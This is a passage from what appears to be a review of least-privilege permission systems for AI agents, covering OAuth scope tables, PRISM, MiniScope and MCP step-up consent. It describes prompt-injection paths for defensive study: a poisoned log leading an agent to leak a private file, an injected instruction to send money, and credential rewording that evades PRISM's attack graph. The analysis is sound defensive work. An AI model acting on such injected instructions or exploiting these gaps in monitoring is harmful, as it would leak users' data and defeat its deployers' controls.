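| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

A company might prefer `cloud-platform.read-only` if it mainly worries about damage to its data, because that scope allows fewer changes, or `bigquery` if it worries about leaks, because that scope gives access to fewer services.

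Google's current documentation casts doubt on this example. It lists `bigquery.readonly` as another accepted scope for both methods on BigQuery projects, including the one that lists projects. In an older copy of Google's machine-readable table, methods such as reading a dataset accept this scope along with both of Xu's. If every method that accepts `bigquery.readonly` also accepts both of Xu's scopes, it authorises less than either scope in the table above, and the task has a single smallest grant. Xu's downloaded table may have omitted the scope. The older copy also suggests why a read-only scope could have 61 methods that change state. Running a query uses POST, a type of web request that often changes data, but Google allows it with read-only scopes. Xu tried to exclude such methods by name, but some may remain.

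The main Graph example is listing and creating permission grants with app-only access. The two minimal grants are again `Directory.ReadWrite.All` and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`. The directory permission covers 355 endpoints and the grant permission covers 11, but Microsoft assigns both the highest value, 4, in its `privilegeLevel` risk rating.

Xu treats the equal rating as failing to distinguish two very different grants. Microsoft does distinguish them in its documentation for creating a grant, where it marks `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` as the least privileged choice and tells developers to use a higher one only if necessary. Xu's file contains similar recommendations, but Xu leaves them out of the study because it measures only which operations each permission authorises.

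The equal rating is also more defensible than it looks from the endpoint counts. Microsoft cautions that a program with `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` can "elevate privileges for any app, user, or group in your organization". Someone who takes over an agent with this permission could use it to authorise access far beyond the 11 endpoints. `Directory.ReadWrite.All` can also be used to create grants, so it poses the same danger. A footprint includes only the operations a permission authorises directly, whereas Spera's closure would also include whatever the agent could obtain by using them.

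### Why privilege levels often tie

A privilege scale gives every permission a number, so a deployer can use it to compare any two grants. When neither grant's footprint contains the other's, the scale either ranks one lower by a rule other than containment or ranks them equal. Xu counted how often such pairs ranked equal, using the highest level in each grant as the grant's level.

Microsoft's four-level scale gives both grants the same rating in 67.4% of incomparable pairs for work accounts and 74.4% for app-only access. But it also does so in about 61% of comparable pairs, where one grant is smaller than the other. When Xu counted each distinct pair only once, the difference between incomparable and comparable pairs almost disappeared. The ties therefore come mostly from the scale having only four levels, and they would be frequent even if every task had a smallest grant.

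Google publishes no such scale, so Xu reconstructed one from *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark for over-privileged agents. *FORTIS* sorts skills and tools for email, online shopping and file handling into five levels, from observation to bulk or administrative control. Xu assigned similar levels to Google's methods based on their names and the type of web request. Depending on the version of the scale, 90.7% to 98.7% of incomparable pairs were rated equal. A version based only on request types gave 92.0% on Google and 89.0% to 92.0% on Graph, so the high rate was due more to the scale than to Google's permissions.

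*FORTIS* avoids this problem in its tests by designing each task to have one lowest-level skill. Reviewers still disagreed with 7 of the 200 labels they checked, mostly over whether one broad tool or several narrow ones gave the agent less privilege.

### Four ways to measure risk

Counting operations is only one way to compare grants that don't contain each other. Xu uses four measures:

- Breadth is the number of operations the grant authorises.
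- Write is the number of those operations that change state.
- Services is the number of separate services the grant reaches. For Graph, Xu counts the top-level parts of endpoint addresses, such as `users` and `groups`.
- Admin records whether the grant reaches any administrative operation.

Two measures reverse a ranking if grant *F* is smaller by one and grant *G* is smaller by the other. This happened for 28.7% of the 150 incomparable pairs on Google, 23.4% of the 565 pairs for Graph's work accounts, and 15.7% of the 363 pairs for app-only access. On Google, the number of writes and the number of services conflicted most often.

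In Microsoft Graph, a minimal grant may also need several permissions. To manage a company's registered applications, an agent can use `Application.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which change state. It can instead combine `AppRegistration.Create` with `Directory.Read.All`, which together reach 297 endpoints, only 20 of which change state. A reviewer who chose the single permission because it looked simpler would give the agent more than seven times as many state-changing endpoints.

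The size of these conflicts depends partly on Xu's choice of measures. Without the services measure, breadth and write disagree on 12.7% of Google's pairs and on 8.1% and 5.2% of the pairs in the two main Graph modes. Counting writes differently raises the Google figure for all four measures only from 28.7% to 29.3%.

For roughly 71% to 84% of incomparable pairs, one grant is smaller on at least one of these four measures and no larger on any other. A deployer who accepts the four measures can choose that grant without deciding which measure matters more. The two grants differ on at least one measure in every Google pair and in all but one pair in each main Graph mode. The measures can still miss a risk, as they do with the permission to create further grants.

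### Acquiring permissions one step at a time

An agent may not know its whole workflow in advance, so it may have to acquire permissions as it goes. Xu tested whether this leaves it with more authority than it needs, using 23,448 synthetic workflows, each with two to eight methods from one of 397 Google interfaces. At each step, one program took the narrowest minimal grant for that method, and it finished with the minimum for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. Another program took the widest minimal grant each time and exceeded the workflow minimum in only 5.5% of cases.

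Choosing the narrowest scope for each step works well here because many of Google's scopes are nested. An agent that reads a BigQuery dataset and later deletes it can request `bigquery.readonly` for the first step and `bigquery` for the second. Since `bigquery` also covers reading, the agent ends with the same authority as if it had requested `bigquery` at the start. In a nested chain of scopes, the widest scope that any step needs determines the agent's final authority, whatever the order of the steps.

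Overlapping scopes can break this pattern. For example, scope *a* might authorise the first operation and four unrelated ones, scope *b* the second operation and four other unrelated ones, and scope *c* both required operations and six more. Granting the narrowest scope at each step would give the agent *a* and then *b*, ten operations in total. Planning both steps together would lead to *c*, which authorises only eight. Xu's results suggest that Google's interfaces seldom have this structure.

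Xu didn't run the test on Graph, but Microsoft's documentation shows how acquiring permissions step by step could leave an agent with more than it needs there. Microsoft recommends `Directory.Read.All` for reading a permission grant and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` for creating one. An agent that reads first and follows both recommendations acquires both permissions, although the second would have covered both steps. If it creates a grant first, it needs no further permission to read one. A program that chose the permission reaching the fewest endpoints would probably avoid the extra permission, because `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` reaches so few.

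This success is consistent with greedy selection's failures at the support desk, where a tool's value and safety depended on the agent's other tools. Xu's test supplies the scopes that authorise each step, so the program doesn't have to estimate how a scope affects task success. Both programs also authorise every method in every workflow, so no workflow can fail for lack of permission. A real agent could still choose the wrong methods or use them incorrectly.

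The test also has no forbidden outcomes. At the support desk, the two minimal grants for answering a ticket each authorise three operations, so a program that counts operations ranks them equally, even though the one with `reply_send` is unsafe. Each of Xu's workflows also stays within a single interface, so the test doesn't cover combinations of separate services.

### Which minimal grants models choose

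Xu asked six frontier models, each from a different vendor, to choose among grants from the tables. In the main experiment, each model saw 285 Graph tasks. The options for a task included its minimal grants and some larger sufficient ones, in random order and without labels. Xu told the models to choose the grant with the least additional authority. Across 1,708 decisions, the models chose:

| Kind of grant | Share of decisions |
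|---|---|
| Minimal | 99.0% |
| Narrowest, counted by operations | 74.1% |
| Smallest on all four measures | 66.7% |
| One that another option matched or beat on every measure | 22.1% |

The last row includes a choice only if the better option was smaller on at least one measure. Nearly all these choices were still minimal, because a grant can be larger than another on every measure and remain minimal if it lacks one operation that the other has. The models would score almost perfectly on a benchmark that checks only for minimality, even though 18.1% of their choices authorised at least twice as many operations as the narrowest option.

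In a separate experiment, all the options were minimal. When the models saw only the permissions' names, they chose the narrowest grant 54.6% of the time. This rose to 79.9% when Xu also told them how many operations each grant authorised. With the counts, three of the models chose the narrowest grant almost every time, while the other three did so in 53.1% to 76.5% of decisions. Names alone therefore seem to give a model too little information to judge how much a grant authorises.

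Choices also varied when the same model repeated a decision. Xu had models make some decisions five times, with more randomness in their output. They made the same choice all five times in 73.7% of cases, with individual models ranging from 46.0% to 92.0%.

These experiments isolate one decision, whereas a working agent would have to write its own permission requests. It could ask for too little or name a scope that doesn't exist, errors that Xu's format rules out. Some of the larger grants in the main experiment were also made artificially, by adding one permission to a minimal grant. Real excessive requests may be harder to recognise, so the 99.0% figure doesn't show that deployed agents rarely ask for too much.

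### Adding permissions and showing alternatives

A vendor can remove some of these choices by adding permissions. If two grants with footprints *A* and *B* are each sufficient for a task, the task needs only operations in *A ∩ B*. A new permission for exactly those shared operations would be smaller than either grant. Xu estimates that vendors could plausibly offer one for 41.3% to 66.9% of incomparable pairs, where a permission of intermediate size within an existing area would be enough. Many other pairs reach different services, and a permission for their shared operations would have to span parts of the catalogue that the vendor normally keeps separate.

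Microsoft is already adding narrower permissions. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) describes `User.Create`, which lets a program create accounts without the much broader `User.ReadWrite.All`. Another new permission, `User.ReadUpdate.All`, is for programs that modify accounts but don't create or delete them. Administrators can also restrict a permission such as `Mail.Send` to particular mailboxes. Xu's tables don't include limits of this kind, so two grants with identical footprints may expose very different amounts of data.

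Xu argues that whoever approves a grant should see the minimal alternatives, because choosing between narrower reach and fewer changes is a decision about risk. MiniScope, a system for limiting agents' permissions, already asks users to approve the set it computes and could also show the other minimal sets. Xu also proposes that benchmarks report which minimal grant an agent chose, with its score on each of the four measures.

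Longer approval screens could make people more likely to approve grants without thinking. A deployer could shorten the list by hiding any grant that another matches or beats on all four measures, which would settle most of the pairs Xu found. The approver would still need to know whether each remaining grant opens an attack path when combined with the agent's existing permissions and memory.

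## PRISM: finding unneeded tools by removing them

Xu's tables list the permissions that authorise each operation, so a program can look up what a task requires. No such table exists for deciding whether an agent needs a terminal to write a bug report. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its environment, withhold some of its tools, and check whether it still completes the task. Their system uses the results to choose a small grant set before the agent starts real work. They assume that some prompt injections will succeed and that the software around the model blocks the agent from using any tool it hasn't been granted.

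### Necessity as a change in success

A simpler method would count how often an agent calls each tool. But agents sometimes call tools they could do without, and a tool they rarely call may be essential. Luo and colleagues instead define a tool's necessity as the difference it makes to the probability of success. For a task *τ*, a tool *t* and a set *S* of other tools:

*N*(*t* | *τ*, *S*) = Pr[success | do(grant *S* and *t*), *τ*] − Pr[success | do(grant *S*, withhold *t*), *τ*]

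The word "do" means that the experimenter sets the grants, instead of comparing runs in which the agent happened to use the tool with runs in which it didn't. For example, an agent might use the terminal mainly on difficult tasks, which could fail more often even if the terminal helps. PRISM resets the sandbox before every run, so the runs differ only in their tools, apart from the model's randomness.

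For a single task, this equals the gain *v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S)*, so it depends on *S* in the same way.

### Predicting success for untried sets

An agent with 47 tools has about 141 trillion possible grant sets, so PRISM tries a few and trains a model to predict the results for the rest. The model estimates the probability of success from a task description and a list of granted tools. It evaluates the tools together, so it can learn that two of them are complements or substitutes. Training rewards the model for predicting the results of sandbox runs and penalises it if its estimate falls when the agent gains a tool. Its estimates for removing a single tool must also match the measured results.

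PRISM first runs each task with all the tools. It then chooses each further run by the highest product of three factors:

- The model's uncertainty about the result, which is greatest when it predicts a 50% chance of success.
- 1 + *η* × the number of high-risk tools granted. These are tools that can cause irreversible effects or carry data out.
- 1 + *κ* × the share of all tools withheld.

The constants *η* and *κ* set how much the last two factors matter. PRISM favours runs with few tools because its final grants will be small, and withholding one tool out of 47 reveals little about how the agent would manage with ten.

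Luo and colleagues compared the predictions with 5,312 labels from real runs:

| Method | Accuracy with one or two tools withheld | Accuracy with 60–80% of tools withheld | Sandbox runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting calls | 66.8% | 55.4% | 0 |
| Asking the agent's own model | 72.1% | 64.9% | 0 |
| Shapley sampling | 83.5% | 75.3% | 6,144 |
| PRISM with random runs | 85.2% | 76.8% | 1,024 |
| PRISM | 88.7% | 81.4% | 512 |

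Shapley sampling averages the gain from adding a tool to many random sets of other tools. PRISM did better with a twelfth as many runs, which would take about 3.6 hours if done one after another.

PRISM's final grants withhold 78.3% of the tools on average, and its predictions for sets with many tools missing are 81.4% accurate. The 88.7% accuracy given in the abstract applies only to sets with one or two tools missing. Because nearly one prediction in five is wrong for sets like the final grants, a deployer should run the chosen set in the sandbox before relying on it.

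### Roles shared by similar tasks

A separate grant set for every task would be hard to review, so PRISM groups tasks into roles and gives each role one grant set. The support desk might have a role for general questions, with `ticket_read` and `reply_draft`, and another for account questions that also has `file_read`.

PRISM forms the roles with an "information bottleneck", a method that compresses data while keeping what is useful for a purpose. It minimises:

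*I(Z; X)* − *β I(Z; Y)* + *λ* × (number of tools + *ρ* × number of high-risk tools)

*Z* is the role, *X* is the record of a run and *Y* is whether the run succeeds. *I* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term discourages roles that fit individual runs too closely, the second favours roles that let tasks succeed, and the third keeps grants small. Changing *β* changes the number of roles. With very few roles, a role must either serve dissimilar tasks badly or hold too many tools. Beyond some point, extra roles hardly help. PRISM stops where the curve of failures against the number of roles bends most sharply, which was at 6.7 roles on average.

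A second model, the router, assigns each new task to a role based only on the task's description. It chose the right role 94.6% of the time, and perfect assignment would have raised task success by 0.8 percentage points. In 6.8% of sessions, the router's confidence was too low to assign a role. The agent then received only the tools shared by the two most likely roles and had to ask the user for any others.

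Such a request can create an unsafe set of tools. Suppose one support role has `ticket_read`, `file_read` and `reply_draft`, and another has `ticket_read` and `reply_send`. Each role is safe on its own, but if the router can't decide between them and the user approves every tool that only one of them has, the agent can read a record with `file_read` and leak it with `reply_send`. The deployer would have to check the combined set before offering it for approval.

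### Choosing tools against the worst entry point

Once PRISM has its roles, it searches for a grant set that would limit an attacker. It first draws a tool reachability graph, in which an arrow from one tool to another means that data from the first can feed the second. PRISM draws an arrow in two cases:

- A field in the first tool's output has the same data type as an input that the second tool requires.
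- In runs with full access, the same piece of text often appears in the first tool's output and later in the second tool's input. This is meant to catch passwords and other credentials.

The attacker takes over one granted tool *e*, the entry point, and follows the arrows through the granted tools *m*. If *H* is the set of all high-risk tools, the blast radius is the share of them that the attacker reaches:

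BR(*m*, *e*) = |Reach(*e*, *m*) ∩ *H*| / |*H*|

PRISM looks for the set *m* with the smallest blast radius when the attacker picks the worst entry point. This is a Stackelberg game, in which PRISM commits to a set and the attacker then responds. The set must also have a predicted success rate of at least 1 − *ε*, averaged over the role's tasks.

A role can meet an average success requirement even if one of its tasks always fails. The strictest setting Luo and colleagues report is *ε* = 0.22, which requires 78% success. If a role has ten equally common tasks that each succeed 93% of the time, removing a tool that one of them needs could reduce that task's success to zero and still leave an average of 83.7%, above the requirement. A deployer who cares about a rare task should set a separate minimum success rate for it.

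A generative flow network, a model that learns to build varied solutions step by step, carries out the search. It adds one tool at a time, and each finished set *m* receives a reward:

*R(m)* = exp[(*α* × predicted success − *γ* × blast radius − *λ* × number of tools) / *T*]

Although PRISM learns by withholding tools, it builds its grants by adding them. The network learns to produce each set with a probability proportional to its reward, so a set with twice the reward should appear twice as often. Only finished sets earn a reward, so a tool with no immediate gain can still be a good choice if it belongs to a successful set. This avoids the problem that stopped greedy selection at the support desk's first step.

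### The failed-release case

Luo and colleagues illustrate PRISM with an operations assistant that has 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk, for a terminal, cloud storage, an issue tracker, team messages and email. One of its frequent tasks is to find a failed software release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. They ran 64 experiments on this kind of task:

| Tools available | Success rate |
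|---|---|
| All 47 | 0.93 |
| All except `cloud.read_file` | 0.05 |
| All except `tracker.create_issue` | 0.08 |
| All except `terminal.execute` | No clear change |
| All except `cloud.delete_file` | No clear change |
| All except `mail.send` | No clear change |

With full access, the agent called `terminal.execute` in 31% of runs to search the logs, so a method based on call counts kept the tool. Without the terminal, the agent used `cloud.read_file` to read a copy of the logs in cloud storage and still finished. The deployer could remove a tool that runs arbitrary commands with no measurable drop in success.

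In the final role, an attacker could reach only one high-risk tool through a poisoned log, `tracker.create_issue`. GuardAgent, a rival system that checks an agent's actions while the agent runs, also allowed the agent to post team messages, which this task doesn't need.

The smaller role may still be dangerous. A log can contain an attacker's text, cloud storage can contain private files, and creating an issue changes the tracker, so the agent has all three properties by Meta's definitions. If outsiders can read the tracker, a hidden instruction in a log could make the agent copy a private file into a bug report. PRISM's blast radius for this role would be 1/21, or less than 5%, even though the task requires both tools on the attack path.

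### Adding tools compared with removing them

`cloud.read_file` and `tracker.create_issue` are strong complements. The agent succeeded only 8% of the time when it had every tool except `tracker.create_issue`, so if extra tools never hurt, it can succeed at most 8% of the time with `cloud.read_file` alone. By the same reasoning, it can succeed at most 5% of the time with `tracker.create_issue` alone. A deployer who starts with no tools and tests them one at a time would see almost no benefit from either and might reject both, while one who starts with all 47 would see success drop sharply when either is removed.

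Removing tools one at a time has the opposite weakness, because two tools that can replace each other can both look unnecessary. If the terminal had been able to do everything that `cloud.read_file` did, for example, a deployer who tested each removal separately might have dropped both. In the experiment, `cloud.read_file` could replace the terminal, but the agent almost always failed when it had the terminal but not `cloud.read_file`.

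When a larger group of tools can substitute for one another, the deployer must withhold them all at once to see that at least one is needed. An assistant with 47 tools has 1,081 pairs and 16,215 groups of three, so 64 experiments can cover only a small part of them. PRISM therefore withholds several tools in some runs and relies on its model for the combinations it hasn't tried.

A deployer with fewer tools could do without such a model by removing one tool at a time, retesting the agent, and restoring the tool if success falls too far. When two tools can substitute for each other, removing one makes the other necessary, so the deployer should try removing the most dangerous tools first, as with `web_fetch` and `reply_send` at the support desk.

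Removing tools requires a realistic sandbox because the agent starts with every dangerous tool. If the deployer can test only on live systems, adding tools is safer because a missing tool usually causes a visible failure instead of a leak.

### A removal test on newer models

PRISM's experiments used four models from 2024. *Eta Given Delta* (Iskandar and Gamez, 2026) reports a smaller removal test with GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had to repair software in 25 tasks. They always had basic tools for editing code and could also use three read-only services: Grafana/Loki for logs, Mattermost for developers' discussions, and Plane for tickets and specifications.

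| Services available | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Grafana/Loki only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| None | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

Neither model solved fewer tasks without Mattermost and Plane, although GPT-5.3-Codex had made 125 of its 204 calls to the three services to those two, and Gemini 57 of its 104. This supports Luo and colleagues' finding that call counts are a poor guide to whether a tool is needed. Iskandar and Gamez removed both services together, which also avoided the problem with substitutes.

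Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each call made success more likely and rated 30 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 125 calls to Mattermost and Plane as useful. A call can therefore help in a particular run even though the agent could have succeeded without the tool, perhaps by finding the same information elsewhere.

The test is too small to settle much. Removing the logs as well made only three or four more tasks fail, and Iskandar and Gamez never removed the logs while keeping the other two services. They also didn't test any tools that change anything, which are the ones a deployer would most like to remove.

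### Results on three benchmarks

Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks with 160 tools from three benchmarks: 76 tasks from AgentDojo, 165 from τ-bench and 84 from ToolEmu. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, allowed 512 sandbox runs per benchmark, and repeated each experiment five times. They also tested Progent, which applies written rules to an agent's tool calls and had the smallest blast radius among the rival systems.

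| | Full access | Progent | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 79.4% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Average tools available | 45.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Blast radius | 100% | 33.8% | 15.9% |
| AgentDojo injection cases with a high-risk action | 58.2% | 20.5% | 6.1% |

The 1.2-point difference in success between PRISM and full access was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21), but a small real loss is still possible. The blast radius comparison favours PRISM because PRISM is designed to minimise that measure and Progent isn't. Luo and colleagues also wrote Progent's rules for these tasks themselves. The injection cases are stronger evidence because they record what agents did.

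But the set of injection cases is incomplete. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 tasks and 629 injection cases across four environments. PRISM was tested with 76 tasks and 63 tools, which is exactly what remains without the Slack environment. Slack was the easiest environment to attack, with 92% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4o. The other three environments have 524 cases, but Luo and colleagues report 486 and don't explain the difference. PRISM might do worse on the full benchmark.

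A much simpler defence also did well on AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the tools it needed before it read any outside text, then blocked the others. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5% without any sandbox experiments. PRISM's 6.1% isn't directly comparable, because it counts cases with any high-risk action rather than attacks that achieve their goal. Luo and colleagues didn't compare PRISM with this filter, so their results don't show how much PRISM improves on it.

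With both methods, removing unneeded tools can't block an attack that needs only the tools the user's task requires, which is true of 17% of AgentDojo's cases. PRISM's remaining failures were mostly in tasks that required permission to change something.

The reduction in tools may also look larger than it would be in practice. Agents with full access had 45.7 tools on average. Whether that average is over benchmarks or tasks, AgentDojo's agents must have had at least 40, but no single AgentDojo environment has more than 28. Luo and colleagues therefore probably combined tools from several environments. Tools from unrelated environments are easy to remove, such as hotel-booking tools from a banking agent.

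The success rates are harder to explain. PRISM's lowest success rate was 71.3%, on ToolEmu, so its average on τ-bench must have been higher. In the original *τ-bench* (2024), GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. *APIGen-MT* (2025) later reported averages of 60.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 52.9% for GPT-4o and 38.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Claude Opus 4.1, a newer model, completed only 54% of the airline tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025).

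The models also vary surprisingly little. Luo and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 2.1 points across their four models and all benchmarks, while the best and worst of the three models in *APIGen-MT* differ by about 22 points. Luo and colleagues' setup may have made the tasks easier. The comparison between PRISM and full access could still be valid, since both used the same setup, but easier tasks might also need fewer tools. Someone else should repeat the experiment before deployers rely on a loss of about one percentage point.

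### What each part of PRISM contributes

Luo and colleagues also tested PRISM with one part missing or replaced:

| Version | Task success | Blast radius | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 78.2% | 15.9% | 6.7 |
| Call counts instead of experiments | 69.5% | 31.2% | 10.8 |
| Random choice of sandbox runs | 76.9% | 20.1% | 7.2 |
| Ordinary clustering instead of the information bottleneck | 77.6% | 22.8% | 13.1 |
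| No attacker in the search | 77.8% | 27.3% | 6.7 |
| Greedy search instead of the flow network | 77.4% | 18.6% | 6.7 |

The removal experiments are the most important part of PRISM. Without them, PRISM removed tools that tasks needed and kept high-risk tools that agents used often but didn't need. Leaving the attacker out of the search increased the blast radius by 11.4 points but barely changed task success, so there were often several useful sets of grants that differed mainly in what an attacker could reach.

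Greedy search did nearly as well as the flow network, with success 0.8 points lower and blast radius 2.7 points higher. At the support desk, by contrast, greedy selection could miss more than half of the possible success. PRISM prepares an initial set of grants for each role before the search, so its greedy version may have started with the essential complementary grants already in place.

The flow network's main advantage is the variety of its options. Luo and colleagues measure the difference between two grant sets by their Jaccard distance, the fraction of their combined tools that appear in only one set. For example, {`ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_draft`} and {`ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_send`} contain four different tools, two of which appear in only one set, so their distance is 0.5. The average distance between PRISM's options was 0.68 with the flow network and 0.19 with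 greedy search. This variety would help an administrator who must choose among minimal grants with different risks, like those in Xu's tables.

But some of the varied options may not work. In the failed-release case, the flow network produced four alternatives, one of which replaced `tracker.create_issue` with `tracker.comment`. The agent had succeeded only 8% of the time without `tracker.create_issue`, even with every other tool available. Either the model's estimate of this option's success was too high, or the option's low blast radius raised its reward enough to offset its low success rate. An administrator who picked it because it suited the team's conventions could end up with an agent that rarely files a bug report.

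### Extra tools and simulated environments

PRISM's predictions rely on the assumption that extra tools never reduce success. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes false, because a longer list gives the agent more chances to choose badly. For example, *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that increasing a library from 100 to 500 tools sometimes lowered accuracy, because the search for tools to match each question returned similar but unsuitable ones in place of the right one.

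Distracting tools may have only a small effect when the agent sees a fixed list. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) compared agents given every available tool with agents given only those selected for the task. Having every tool changed success by −2.9 points (95% interval −7.0 to 0.5), so the test didn't establish a loss. It also gave the agent nearly 17,000 more tokens of text to process. A 2.9-point loss would still be larger than the 1.2-point difference between PRISM and full access, so removing distracting tools could have hidden some of the harm from removing useful ones.

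Luo and colleagues caution that tool results vary less in their simulated environments than in real use, so PRISM may also classify some tools as unnecessary too readily. In the failed-release case, the agent could do without the terminal because cloud storage had a copy of the logs. If that copy were sometimes late or incomplete in practice, the terminal would be more useful than the experiments suggested. New kinds of task cause a similar problem, because the roles are based on earlier tasks.

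### Attack paths missing from the graph

Luo and colleagues checked the reachability graph on 200 random combinations of grant set and entry point. The graph included 93.8% of the tools an attacker could actually reach and 0.7 extra tools on average, mostly because two tools used the same data type for unrelated things. It missed a path in seven cases, each time because the model had reworded a credential when passing it on. For example, if one tool returns "the password is blue sky, without the space" and the agent enters "bluesky" into another, PRISM's text matching finds no connection.

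An attacker could exploit this by telling the agent to reword or encode what it finds. The attacker can also put a tool's inputs in the hidden instruction. In one AgentDojo attack, the instruction tells a banking agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The agent doesn't need another tool to get the account number, so the attack can work without an arrow in the graph. A more cautious measure would count every granted high-risk tool as reachable once the agent reads an outsider's text.

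An even more basic problem is that each arrow connects only two tools. A leak at the support desk requires outside text, a private record and a way out together, and the graph can't express this joint requirement. For AgentDojo and τ-bench, Luo and colleagues also classified every tool that only reads data as low-risk. By that standard, the support desk's high-risk tools would be `reply_send`, `reply_draft` and `web_fetch`:

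| Grant set | High-risk tools reached | Blast radius | Can a record leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ticket_read`, `reply_send` | `reply_send` | 1/3 | No |
| `ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_draft` | `reply_draft` | 1/3 | No |
| `ticket_read`, `file_read`, `reply_send` | `reply_send` | 1/3 | Yes |
| `file_read`, `web_fetch` | `web_fetch` | 1/3 | Yes |

All four sets have the same blast radius, although only two of them are safe. Since `reply_send` resolves more tickets than `reply_draft`, PRISM's search would select the unsafe set of three tools over the safe one. Classifying `file_read` as high-risk wouldn't help, because both of those sets contain it.

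*Unsafe Only in Combination* avoids this problem with hyperedges, which can each connect three or more tools. A deployer could also keep PRISM's experiments and search, then compute the closure of each finished tool set and reject the unsafe ones.

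## Granting permissions while the agent works: MiniScope and causal gating

PRISM chooses an agent's tools before the agent starts real work, so it must predict a new task's needs from earlier tasks. A deployer can instead start with few permissions and add more during the task. The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification describes a procedure for this, and two research systems automate the choice of permissions. MiniScope finds permissions for the agent's whole plan, while risk-aware causal gating shows the agent only the tools for its next step. Both can give the agent much less authority than a full grant would, but neither checks whether several permissions together open an attack path.

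### MCP's step-up requests

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how an application gets OAuth scopes from a server and adds to them later:

1. The application contacts the server without an access token. The server refuses and names the scopes the request needs.
2. The application asks for those scopes. Once the user approves, it receives a token that carries them.
3. Later, the agent makes a call that the token doesn't cover. The server refuses with the error `insufficient_scope` and names the scopes for that call.
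4. The application requests a new token with the old scopes and the new ones, then retries the call.

If the server specifies no scopes in the first step, the application requests everything on the server's published list. That list should contain only the scopes for basic functions. If it contains every scope the server supports, the application requests them all at the start. In the third step, the server should specify all the scopes for the call at once, so that the application can request both scopes together when an operation needs two complementary ones.

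Model Context Protocol (2025) added this incremental consent in its November 2025 version, which didn't make clear whether new scopes should replace the old ones or be added to them. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes an endless loop that could result. If an application with permission to read requests a token only for writing, it loses permission to read. Its next read fails, it requests a token only for reading, and it can no longer write. The current procedure prevents this by having the application combine the scopes and limit its retries.

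The procedure has no step for giving a scope back, so the agent's authority only grows. WunderGraph quotes MCP's security guidance as recommending an initial set with only low-risk discovery and read operations. But at the support desk, an agent that starts with the read-only permissions `ticket_read` and `file_read` already has access to outside text and private records, so the first permission to send anything out completes an attack path.

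The server that receives this last request may be unable to detect the danger, because each token is valid for only one server. If one server handles tickets and replies and another holds customer records, neither has information about what the agent can do on the other. The application has both tokens and could check the combination, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

Support for these requests is also incomplete. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers that run as local programs get their credentials another way. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reported having to log out and repeat the whole consent process to add a scope. One bug report doesn't show how common this is, but the extra work gives users a reason to approve everything at the start.

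### Permission hierarchies in MiniScope

An agent that requests a scope whenever a call fails can end up with scopes that a later scope makes unnecessary. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by having the agent first submit a plan of its tool calls. MiniScope then calculates which scopes the plan needs, asks the user for any that are missing, and checks every call. Zhu and colleagues trust the user's decisions and assume that each service's tools work as documented, but they don't trust the model or the data that services return.

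MiniScope builds a hierarchy of scopes from the services' public documentation, which lists the methods each scope authorises. It places one scope below another if the higher scope authorises all the lower one's methods and at least one more. Scopes that authorise the same methods share a place in the hierarchy.

Comparing the methods that permissions authorise is more reliable than comparing their names. In Google Calendar, `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly`, but it authorises fewer methods. But comparing methods ignores which data each permission opens. MiniScope treats `events.public.readonly` and `events.owned.readonly` as equivalent because they authorise the same methods, although one covers public events and the other events the user owns. A deployer who cares about private data would want to distinguish between them.

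Google Calendar's scope hierarchy has five levels, and 24 of the service's 37 methods accept scopes from more than one branch. Slack has 84 scopes in a nearly flat hierarchy. Most methods in a flat hierarchy accept only one scope, so there is little choice between scopes.

### Choosing scopes with an integer program

MiniScope uses an integer program to choose the scopes. The variable *x*ᵥ is 1 if the agent gets scope *v* and 0 otherwise. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it authorises, and the program minimises

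Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

subject to one requirement per planned call: the agent must get at least one scope that authorises it. If the agent already has some scopes, the program sets their variables to 1 and looks for the cheapest addition.

Suppose the support desk's ticket service has six methods and three scopes:

| Scope | Methods | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `tickets.read` | List tickets, read a ticket, open an attachment | 3 |
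| `replies.draft` | Read a ticket, open an attachment, create a draft, edit a draft | 4 |
| `desk.full` | All five methods above, and send a reply | 6 |

The agent plans to read a ticket and create a draft. With *r*, *d* and *f* for the three scopes in order, the program minimises 3*r* + 4*d* + 6*f* under two requirements:

- Reading a ticket: *r* + *d* + *f* ≥ 1
- Creating a draft: *d* + *f* ≥ 1

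The optimal solution is `replies.draft` alone, with an objective value of 4. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would have added `tickets.read`, which the agent doesn't need.

Now suppose the agent plans to list the tickets and create a draft. Only `tickets.read` and `desk.full` authorise listing, so the first requirement becomes *r* + *f* ≥ 1. The two narrow scopes add up to 3 + 4 = 7, compared with 6 for `desk.full`, so the program selects `desk.full`, which also lets the agent send replies.

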